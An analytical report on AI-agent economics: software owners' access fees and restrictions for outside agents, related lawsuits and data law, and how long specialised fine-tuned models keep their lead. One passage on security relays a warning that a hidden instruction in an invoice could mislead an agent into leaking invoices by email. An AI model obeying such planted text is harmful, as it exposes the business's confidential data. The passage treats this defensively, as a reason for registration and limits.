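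Application companies can protect themselves from both. Other sites can copy model weights if the licence allows it, and a company that has downloaded its base model doesn't need Hugging Face to run it. An OpenRouter customer can specify a model instead of letting the service choose, or buy directly from a host. The new owners would have more influence over small companies that accept the default settings, and over new developers that need a place for users to find their models.

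## What owners of business software and data can charge agents

An application company that runs an open model on its own chips no longer depends on a model provider, but its agent still has to work in software that other firms own. The refund agent, for example, can't help the customer who bought the kettle without access to the shop's order system. The owner of that system decides how agents connect and how much to charge for access, and it may be able to charge more as models get cheaper.

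### How an agent connects

Most agents use an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program can send to another. The refund agent looks up orders this way. Each request carries a key that identifies the shop's account, so the software's owner can count requests, slow them down, charge for them or cancel the key. APIs differ, so many companies use connectors, ready-made programs that translate between two products.

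The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, removes much of the translation. The software owner runs a server that lists the tools and describes each in words, so the harness can pass the list directly to the model. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, runs MCP servers that let Claude, ChatGPT or a company's own agent act for an authorised user.

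With another standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), the outside agent sends a request to the owner's agent, which does the work. The owner chooses the model for that step, so an application company can't save money on it by using its own cheap model.

An agent can also operate the screen like a person. It takes screenshots, and the harness clicks and types according to the model's output. This works without an API, but it is slow, uses many tokens and may fail when the layout changes.

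| Route | What the software owner controls |
|---|---|
| API | Keys, number of requests, price per request |
| Connector | The same, plus any fee the connector's maker pays |
| MCP server | Which tools are on the list and who can use them |
| A2A | The agent that does the work, its model and its price |
| Screen | Logins, software that detects bots, terms of service |

### Why cheap models can enrich software owners

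Models and business software are complements, because an agent needs both to finish a task. Suppose one provider sells the only suitable model at m dollars per task, and one tool owner sells access to the only suitable software at t dollars. Neither has any costs, and the application companies pass both prices on to customers without a margin. Customers buy Q thousand tasks a month, where

Q = 100 − (m + t)

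The model provider earns m(100 − m − t) thousand dollars, which is highest at m = (100 − t)/2. By the same reasoning, the tool owner's best price is t = (100 − m)/2. Both equations hold only if each firm charges $33.33. Customers then pay $66.67 per task and buy 33,300 tasks, and each firm earns $1.11 million a month.

Suppose competition from open models drives m to zero. The tool owner raises its price to $50 and earns $2.5 million, but the total that customers pay still falls from $66.67 to $50. The table adds two cases in which customers can get the same records and actions elsewhere for $10 per task, so the tool owner can't charge more than that. The table shows earnings and gains in thousands of dollars a month.

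| Situation | Model price | Tool price | Customer pays | Provider earns | Tool owner earns | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller of each | $33.33 | $33.33 | $66.67 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| Model free, one tool owner | $0 | $50 | $50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Model free, tool price limited to $10 | $0 | $10 | $10 | 0 | 900 | 4,050 |
| One model provider, tool price limited to $10 | $45 | $10 | $55 | 2,025 | 450 | 1,013 |

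When the model becomes free, the tool owner gains twice as much as the customers do. More generally, the formula for t implies that the tool owner raises its price by 50 cents for every dollar the model's price falls. On the invented invoice for the kettle refund, switching to an open model saved 30 cents, and a tool owner in this position would take 15 cents of that.

The tool owner loses its power if customers have a good alternative, such as a rival order system or a copy of the records in their own database, or if a law limits access fees to cost. A copy helps only with reading. The agent can use it to look up the kettle order but still has to record the refund in the live system. Long contracts can also delay a price rise by several years.

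### Salesforce's charges per action

Salesforce already charges for each action that its own agents take. Customers pay in credits, which cost $500 per 100,000, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing*. The table converts some rates from Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) to dollars at that price.

| Use | Credits | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One action by a Salesforce agent | 20 | 10 cents |
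| One action by a voice agent | 30 | 15 cents |
| One standard action by Slackbot, the agent in Slack | 40 | 20 cents |
| One prompt to a model the customer supplies | 2 | 1 cent |
| One "advanced" prompt to a model Salesforce supplies | 16 | 8 cents |
| One customer request resolved by Help Agent | 400 | $2.00 |

On the plans that charge for prompts, a customer that brings its own model can save up to 7 cents per prompt but still pays 10 cents per action.

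Salesforce is preparing to charge outside agents. In April 2026 it announced Headless 360, which makes everything on its platform available through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands. Salesforce quoted its co-founder Parker Harris asking, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" The company sells much of its software by the user, so it could lose revenue if customers replaced users with agents. Suppose a shop cancels ten subscriptions at $150 a month each because an agent now does the work. At 10 cents per action, the agent would have to take 15,000 actions a month for Salesforce to recover the $1,500.

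On 18 August, Salesforce listed two future charges for headless use: one for each record an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes, and one for each automated process it starts. By 31 August, it had replaced them with a single charge per "interaction", still without a price. In October, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that companies would soon have to register outside agents, as a step towards charging for each use. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported on 3 December that Salesforce now divides agents into two types. The more autonomous ones, "enterprise" agents, will use credits when they connect through its MCP server.

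If Salesforce charged outside agents the same 10 cents per action, and the kettle refund needed two actions in its software, the fee would be 20 cents. Running the model for that refund costs 5.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and 0.8 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If a resolution needed five actions, the fee would be 50 cents, about half the revenue of an agent that charges 99 cents per resolution, as Intercom's Fin did at launch.

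Such fees would give companies a new reason to train their own models. Cursor already lowers the training reward for attempts that make many tool calls, and an application company could do the same for calls that cost money. In *The AI Bill You're Not Watching*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), researchers at Salesforce, point out that companies track their token bills, but agents also use other company resources.

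Huxiu's commentary *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026) reports that ServiceNow and Workday also charge for their agent-management software, ServiceNow by the action and Workday by points.

### Connector fees and Slack's limits

Salesforce also charges the companies that make connectors. This led to a dispute with Fivetran, whose software copies business data from one system to another. According to Salesforce Ben's *Fivetran vs Salesforce Dispute*, a company that distributes an API integration pays a flat fee that rises in tiers with its number of users. Salesforce takes a 15% share of revenue only from apps built on its platform. A flat fee is easier to plan for than a charge per action, because the connector's maker pays nothing extra when an agent takes more actions. Connector makers may still pass the fee on to customers through higher prices.

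Slack, which Salesforce owns, limited access instead of raising the price. In May 2025 it changed its terms to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also restricted new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app can read 21,600 messages a day and would need about 231 days to copy a company's 5 million old messages.

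The restriction was a problem for companies such as Glean, whose search tool covers all of a customer's software and works best with its own index of the data. Apps that a customer builds for its own use kept the higher limits. Slack later offered a search interface and an MCP server that let agents look up messages as needed. This is enough for many tasks, but every lookup goes through Slack, which could start charging for each search.

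### SAP's rules for outside agents

Many large companies keep their accounts, purchasing and supply-chain records in software from SAP. On 27 April 2026, SAP published a policy that allows autonomous agents to use its APIs only through routes it has approved. Large-scale copying of data must also go through approved routes.

SAP and its critics disagree about how restrictive this is. SAP (2026) told customers in a presentation that they could use any outside AI platform that connects through A2A or MCP, and that the policy did not force them to use Joule, SAP's AI assistant. According to Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), however, Microsoft's Copilot would have to go through a Joule agent to read a company's ledger. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026) reports that SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas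 Saueressig, also said that A2A through Joule was the only way for agents to connect.

If Saueressig's version is right, SAP would allow rival agents but would do part of their work itself and could set the price. An application company would then have less use for a specialised model of its own, at least for the steps inside SAP.

SAP has not published its prices for 2027. Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, is free until 31 December 2026. Forrester expects SAP to charge once customers depend on these services, and advises customers to write price ceilings into any renewal they sign this year. Huxiu reports that SAP has already begun charging per call for its gateway for connecting other software. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has said that customers do not have to pay for access to their own data. That would still allow SAP to charge for the agent or gateway that fetches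 the data.

Customers that copy data out of SAP through an older interface, ODP-RFC, also face a deadline of 31 December. SAP released a patch on 9 June that blocks this use. Forrester warned that a manufacturer sending its finance data to Microsoft's analytics software would lose the connection that day, but SAP let affected customers suspend the patch until the deadline.

In March 2025, the process-mining company Celonis sued SAP in California, claiming that SAP used its control of customers' data to shut out rivals, partly by charging fees to extract it. Celonis reads records from a company's systems to find delays and waste, and SAP sells a competing product, Signavio. In July 2026, Germany's cartel office decided not to open an abuse case against SAP over alleged obstacles to data access (*Bundeskartellamt sieht von Missbrauchsverfahren gegen SAP ab*, 2026). That decision does not bind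 the American court.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that stopped Perplexity's AI assistant from working inside Amazon accounts. The assistant is an optional part of Perplexity's browser, Comet, and can find and buy products by using Amazon's site as a shopper would. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next.

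The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. The case depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal law against hacking applies to a person who deliberately enters a computer without permission. The judges decided that the shopper, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

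Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's lawsuit can continue because the appeals judges had sent the case back to the lower court.

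The ruling probably gives most business agents less protection than it gives Comet. The judges accepted that the browser on the user's computer contacted Amazon's servers, and that Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The refund agent's harness, however, usually runs on the application company's servers and contacts the order system from there. In an earlier case, the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, and the ruling does not stop it from blocking them by technical means.

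### Health records and Epic

Epic's software holds the records of a large share of American hospital patients. Particle Health, which gathers patient records for other companies, sued Epic in September 2024, claiming that Epic had cut off some of Particle's customers to protect its own business with health insurers. Epic replied that some Particle customers had obtained records by falsely claiming they needed them for treatment. A federal judge in New York dismissed some of the claims in September 2025 but let the main monopoly claims go ahead.

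Agent companies can depend on a software owner that also competes with them. Abridge writes notes from doctors' conversations, and the notes are most useful if they go straight into the patient's record, which is often in Epic's software. In August 2025, Epic announced its own note-writing tool, built with Microsoft. Abridge can reduce its model costs by training on Nemotron, but this doesn't make it less dependent on Epic.

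### Load, security and liability

Software owners have practical reasons to limit agents. SAP says automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and causes sudden peaks that its APIs were not built to handle. A person might open 50 records in a day, while a badly designed agent could request the same 50 every few seconds. If customers share servers, one customer's agent can slow the software for the others.

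SAP also warns about "shadow agents" that employees connect without approval, and about attacks on the tools that agents use. An agent allowed to read invoices and send emails could leak the invoices if a hidden instruction in one of them misled it. If the agent posts a wrong payment, the customer may blame the owner of the accounting system as well as the agent's maker. An owner that can identify each agent and limit what it does can more easily prevent such mistakes or trace them afterwards.

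These reasons support registration, rate limits and a fee that covers the cost of the traffic. They do less to justify rules that favour the owner's own agents, since SAP's Joule agents also create load and can make mistakes. Two days after the policy came out, DSAG, the association of SAP's German-speaking users, asked SAP to clarify it and make it more specific (*New SAP API Policy*, 2026).

Forrester sees the policy as a response to SAP's weak position in AI. It argues that SAP could have charged for good products without restricting competitors. Huxiu cites a DSAG survey in which only 3% of customers used SAP's own AI in production, while 77% of those running AI used tools from other companies, such as Microsoft. SAP objected to the sample size.

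### Owners that sell their own agents

A tool owner that also sells an agent can squeeze its rivals' margins, much as a model provider can, because it does not pay its own access fee. Suppose a rival's model costs 6 cents per refund and the owner charges the rival another 20 cents per refund for access. The rival has to charge at least 26 cents to cover these costs, while the owner makes money at any price above its own model and software costs. An open model also makes this easier, because the owner can download the same weights as its rivals.

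Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, took this route with its Qwen-based model. Intercom, which sells software that support staff use to answer customers, uses a Qwen model for part of Fin's work. Both companies have records of how people do the work, and neither needs another firm's permission to access its own product.

SAP and Salesforce also sell agents, though their models are not necessarily open. In October, SAP (2026) announced that the drug company Novartis had begun piloting a procurement assistant that the two companies developed together. SAP can test such an agent inside the customer's purchasing system, while an outside company would first need an approved way to connect to it.

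### What the law says about access

American law gives application companies no general right to connect to another firm's software. In a 2004 case involving Verizon, the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist can refuse to deal with a rival, with narrow exceptions. Celonis and Particle therefore have to prove that the owner harmed competition, which takes years and costs a lot. The Perplexity ruling limits one method owners have used against agents, but it does not require them to provide an API or charge a fair price for it.

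Health records are an exception. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids "information blocking", with penalties for software developers of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may charge for access and make a reasonable profit, but the fee has to relate to its costs and can't depend on whether the buyer is a competitor. The rule also has exceptions for privacy and security, under which an owner can refuse some requests. In the pricing example, a rule like this would move the market from the second row of the table towards the third.

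European law gives customers stronger rights to their data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, individuals can ask for the personal data they have provided in machine-readable form. The kettle's buyer could use this right to obtain her order history, but the shop could not use it to connect an agent to its order system.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful to the shop. It covers cloud services, including most business software used over the internet, and gives customers the right to take their data to another provider. Software providers must also offer open interfaces free of charge, both for switching and for using two services side by side. For side-by-side use, a provider may charge for moving data out, but only what the transfer costs it.

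An application company could argue that its agent is the second service and should therefore get free access to the interfaces. The tool owner could reply that an agent that changes records and starts processes is using the software itself, not just moving data, and that the owner may charge for this use. The outcome would decide whether fees like Salesforce's can apply to most of an agent's work in Europe or only part of it.

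From 12 January 2027, the Data Act will ban charges for switching to another provider. This should limit what owners of simple software can charge, because a shop can replace its order system fairly quickly. The ban will be less help to a manufacturer that would need years to move its accounts, stock and purchasing away from SAP.

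## How long a specialised agent keeps its advantage

Harvey's competitors can also download Kimi K3 and train it on legal work. A company with its own model therefore stays ahead only if it has something others can't quickly copy. Eoghan McCabe, chief executive of Intercom (since renamed Fin), argued in March 2026 that a company using the same general model as everyone else has "no durable differentiation". The investor Tunguz (2026), who quotes McCabe, suspects that specialised models also lose their lead as general ones improve.

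### Learning from use

The usual argument for a lasting lead is that customers make the model better. An agent with more customers handles more requests, so its logs contain more of the unusual cases in which it fails. The company turns those failures into practice tasks, trains a better model and wins more customers. According to *2026 is the year of fine-tuned small models*, a company with more data than its competitors can also have a better model. Fireworks AI argues that the advantage compounds, because every failure in live use and every better base model feeds the next round of training. Fireworks has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the training.

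How much a larger company benefits depends on how rare the remaining failures are. Suppose an agent needs 20 examples to learn to handle a new kind of refund request. One company handles a million requests a month and its rival handles 50,000.

| How often the request comes up | Larger company waits | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 requests | 1.4 hours | 1.2 days |
| Once in 10,000 requests | 6 days | 4 months |

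The larger company has a real head start only on rare requests. A hundred kinds of request that each come up once in 10,000 requests would make up 1% of the total, so the head start would add at most one percentage point to the share of requests the agent settles. It would matter more in work where a rare mistake is very damaging, such as handling a takeover or making a diagnosis.

The rival could also invent examples instead of waiting for them, as Harvey and Cursor did for part of their training. Cursor also learns from live use, but neither Cursor nor Intercom has published a test that separates the effect of its customers' data from that of its other changes.

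### What contracts allow

A company can learn from its customers' data only if their contracts permit it. Doyle (2025), in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, sets out Intercom's terms and confirms that all of Fin's current custom models started from open-weight ones. Besides the customers mentioned earlier, Intercom excludes trial accounts and customers that signed a negotiated contract before September 2025. Large companies usually negotiate their contracts, so Intercom may be unable to learn from some of its biggest customers until they renew.

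Intercom also trains only on Fin's conversations, not on those between a customer's own staff and the public. The staff conversations could be among the most useful examples, since staff often handle requests that Fin failed to settle. Intercom can identify these requests, but it has to get good answers to them elsewhere. Customers can opt out at any time, and Intercom then stops making new training data from their conversations, but it doesn't promise in its terms to remove what existing models have already learned.

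A company has to buy or invent whatever its contracts don't provide, and rivals can often get the same things.

| Source of training data | Example | What a rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the company's own agent | Fin's conversations | Collect its own, once it has customers |
| Tasks from outside experts | Harvey's work with the data company Mercor | Hire the same experts, unless the deal is exclusive |
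| Synthetic tasks | Cursor's deleted software features | Generate similar ones |
| Content the company owns | Thomson Reuters's legal material | License it, or do without |

GLM-5.2 had no special access to Thomson Reuters's material, but it did about as well on the company's legal tests as the model trained on that material. This casts doubt on the expectation that owning the content best protects a specialised agent's advantage.

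### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had an unusually large collection of financial text. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used it to train a model with 50 billion weights from scratch. The team assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Training took about 53 days on 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or some 650,000 chip-hours.

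Much of the financial text was not exclusive to Bloomberg. Web pages accounted for 298 billion tokens, while Bloomberg's own news and analysis came to only 5 billion.

BloombergGPT beat three general models, one of them more than three times its size, on four of five public finance tests. Wu and colleagues published the results in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT. For each task, the last column of the table gives the best score from a small model trained for that task alone. All figures are out of 100.

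| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company earnings | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 51.1 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and may not have used exactly the same test questions, but GPT-4's 33-point lead on earnings questions is too large for slightly different questions to explain.

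The small models held up better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. They clearly beat it on the headline and name tests and came within two points of it on both sentiment tests. A general model could learn about finance from public text, but it had not been trained on one dataset's particular labels. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) draws a similar lesson from political science. It argues that as general models improve, building a new model for one field becomes less worthwhile, and researchers should fine-tune the latest general model instead.

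Today's application companies mostly follow that advice, so they are in a better position than Bloomberg was. When a stronger base appears, they can train it without paying for general training again. But new competitors arrive more often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, while the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months.

### How quickly fine-tuned leads shrink

Recent medical studies compare specialised and general models at one point in time. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every specialised medical model. Size could explain much of that gap, because MedGemma, a medical model with only 27 billion weights, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

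*MedMeta* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training because it compares MedGemma with Gemma, the general model it is based on. Both models wrote conclusions for medical reviews. MedGemma did significantly better without the source documents, but when both models received them, neither experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. For this kind of work, a company might gain more from a good search system than from fine-tuning.

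Specialised products can still outperform general models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts ranked the medical tool OpenEvidence first on questions doctors had asked in practice. The same paper cites a study in which general models beat specialised clinical tools on standard benchmarks, so the type of question may matter. OpenEvidence also searches medical literature, so its ranking is weak evidence of how good the model is on its own.

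Fine-tuning adds less to a stronger base model. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned small models to choose between fixed options, such as categories for a bank customer's question. Training raised the score of a model with 0.6 billion weights from 22.2% to 60.5% on the banking test. A model with 4 billion weights was already fairly good at such choices before training, and it improved mainly in the business areas its training covered.

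The clearest evidence of how long an advantage lasts comes from coding. Moonshot's own Kimi K2.7 Code had matched Composer 2 by July, so the lead that Cursor gained with that model in March lasted four months at most. Cursor stayed ahead because by then it had trained again and released Composer 2.5, which scored 10.5 points higher than K2.7 Code.

In law, a new generation of general models has brought gains about as large as those from Harvey's training. On Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard, the share of tasks passed rose 8.4 points between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, from 9.4% to 17.8%. Harvey reports that training Kimi K3 to produce Tenet added 8.9 points. The open models improved more, from 2.7% for Kimi K2.7 Code to 14.9% for Kimi K3, though the older model was built for programming. If the next generation brings a similar gain, a law firm could get roughly Tenet's performance from a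 model not trained specifically for legal work.

### Suppliers that also train rivals

A company without its own researchers can hire the firms that trained its competitors' models. Harvey worked with Fireworks AI, Baseten, Applied Compute and Engram, and Bridgewater worked with Thinking Machines. These suppliers make money by training models for many customers. Fireworks mentions both Harvey and its competitor Legora as legal companies that need a particular writing style.

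The methods are also becoming easier to use. In a demonstration for Fireworks, Sinan Ozdemir had a coding agent follow the company's instructions for training Kimi K3 to answer questions about screenshots. After three hours, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on questions kept out of training. That is a much simpler task than a takeover memo, but no specialist had to design the training run. Y Combinator's *Understudy Labs* page describes a start-up's open-source kit that records a company's requests, tests cheaper models on them and trains a replacement.

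A training service can't give one customer's tasks or logs to another without permission, but its staff can use what they learn about settings, judges and common failures when they work for other customers. Harvey has published many such details itself. So a good training method probably gives a company a few months' head start, while a large collection of well-checked tasks takes longer to copy.

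### Customers that train their own

Customers can use the same services. One of Harvey's two research goals is to let law firms build and own specialised models. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, told Artificial Lawyer that these models could capture how a firm works with a particular long-standing client. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis has announced a $500 million AI investment and is working with the software company Palantir. Kirkland is also hiring people who have run clusters of AI chips, which Artificial Lawyer takes as a sign that the firm plans to train open models. The start-up Perceptron ML trains systems on each law firm's own cases and runs them in the firm's own environment, according to its Y Combinator page.

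Few law firms are likely to go as far as Kirkland. The investment firm Activant Capital points out that hosting a leading model requires chips, engineers, testing, security approval and regular replacements. It expects the 10 to 20 law firms with the largest innovation budgets to run open models for routine work within two to three years, but to keep renting closed ones for their most important cases.

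If Harvey trains a separate model for each law firm, it can't pool what those models learn without the firms' agreement. The firms have good reason to refuse, since they compete with each other and have to protect their clients' secrets. Harvey could still sell them its harness, tasks and training expertise, but its business would look more like a training service, and new customers would do less to improve Harvey's own model.

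### What survives a new base model

When a company moves to a better base, it loses the trained add-on but keeps most of what it used to make it.

| Part | What happens with the next base |
|---|---|
| Trained weights or LoRA add-on | Lost |
| Logs | Kept, though the new model will fail on different requests |
| Practice tasks | Kept, though some become too easy |
| Graders | Kept, but they need checking against stronger work |
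| Harness | Mostly kept, with new instructions and settings |

Models trained to grade other models' answers may lose accuracy sooner than they appear to. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on older models' answers and found that all of them did worse at grading newer models' answers. Retraining on recent answers helped, improving a judge with 24 billion parameters by 4.4 points and one with 8 billion by 3.2 on one test of general knowledge. A company that reuses an old judge without checking it could reward the wrong answers.

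The parts that survive also make the next round quicker and cheaper, which lengthens the lead. The earlier break-even formula counted savings on rented models, which a company can make even if its agent is no better than its rivals'. A lead over those rivals has to earn its extra profit before they catch up. Suppose a company starts training on the day a new base comes out, and the following base matches its trained model without any training. If bases arrive every B months and training takes t months, the lead lasts B − t months. To recover a training cost of F in that time, the company needs extra profit each month of

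F ÷ (B − t)

Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a notable open model comes out every four to six months, so the table uses B = 5. The small-model budget is the $500,000 from earlier, and the cost and speed of retraining the model are invented. The last row counts only the cost of chips for a project like Tenet.

| Project | Cost | Training time | Length of lead | Extra profit needed per month |
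|---|---|---|---|---|
| First small model | $500,000 | 2 months | 3 months | $167,000 |
| Small model, retrained on the next base | $200,000 | 1 month | 4 months | $50,000 |
| First very large model | $3 million | 2 months | 3 months | $1 million |
| Very large model, retrained | $2.1 million | 2 months | 3 months | $700,000 |

If the refund company makes 50 cents of gross profit on each request it settles, its better model has to let it settle about 333,000 more requests a month to earn $167,000. For the retrained version, 100,000 more are enough. The reduction is much smaller for the very large model, because the company has to pay for most of the computing again.

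The result depends heavily on when the next base model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 after only three months. At that pace, the first small model's lead lasts one month, and its developer has to earn all $500,000 in that month. If the lead shrinks steadily instead of ending suddenly, the extra profit has to start at twice the figures in the table. On the other hand, a customer who signs a two-year contract because of a short lead keeps paying after the lead has gone.

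### One leader, many specialists or a new owner

One company could dominate each trade only if customers let it pool their data and that data kept improving its model faster than rivals could improve theirs by other means. Customer service fits these conditions best, because it has a huge number of similar conversations and Intercom's contracts allow it to learn from many of them. Salesforce (2026) reported that Fin had more than 30,000 companies as customers and an average resolution rate of 76% in September, compared with Intercom's figure of 73.1% in March. But new base models and better search could also have produced that gain, and Intercom's rival Decagon has its own models too. There is little sign of a single winner in law, where Harvey competes with Legora, Thomson Reuters and possibly some of its own customers.

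Many small specialists could survive if training stays cheap and the work differs enough between niches. Fireworks AI says that Heidi, which writes clinical notes, trains a separate model for each medical specialty because a psychiatrist's note looks quite different from an orthopaedic surgeon's. Callstack's Apex (unrelated to Intercom's Apex) is a coding model for React Native, a set of tools for building mobile apps. Callstack reports that Apex scored 87.8% on React Native tasks, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cost 3.7 times as much. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.3% and cost only about 1.5 times as much as Apex, so one more price cut by OpenAI could remove most of Callstack's advantage. A specialist in this position needs low fixed costs, or customers who also pay it for something other than the model.

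The strongest evidence so far is for absorption by larger firms. SpaceX, a model provider, took over Cursor in August. Salesforce, a tool owner, agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026) and closed the deal on 10 September. Cursor and Fin have two of the best-documented specialised models, but two sales don't establish a rule, and Harvey and Abridge remain independent.

Being acquired makes sense for an agent company if the buyer has something it needs and can't easily rent. SpaceX had computing power, and Cursor wanted to train a much larger model from scratch. According to The Decoder, growing competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied most of Cursor's models, probably also made a wealthy owner more attractive. Cursor was selling from a strong position, since its revenue had reached $3 billion a year by the end of April, up from $2 billion in February.

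Model providers can also enter a specialist field without acquiring a company. Artificial Analysis's legal leaderboard includes Astra for Law 6.2, apparently a legal version of OpenAI's general model. It averages 0.03 serious hallucinations per task, the same as the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so OpenAI's general models may already put competitive pressure on specialised legal agents.

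Salesforce already had customers, records and its own agent, Agentforce. The purchase added a proven support agent, Fin, and the team that trains its models. In March, McCabe had argued that the model would set companies apart, but when the sale closed he said the deal's big strategic benefit was access to far more businesses. If Salesforce goes ahead with its charges for outside agents, Fin's competitors will pay a fee that, for Fin, only moves money within the same company. Fin could then keep its customers even after rival models have caught up.
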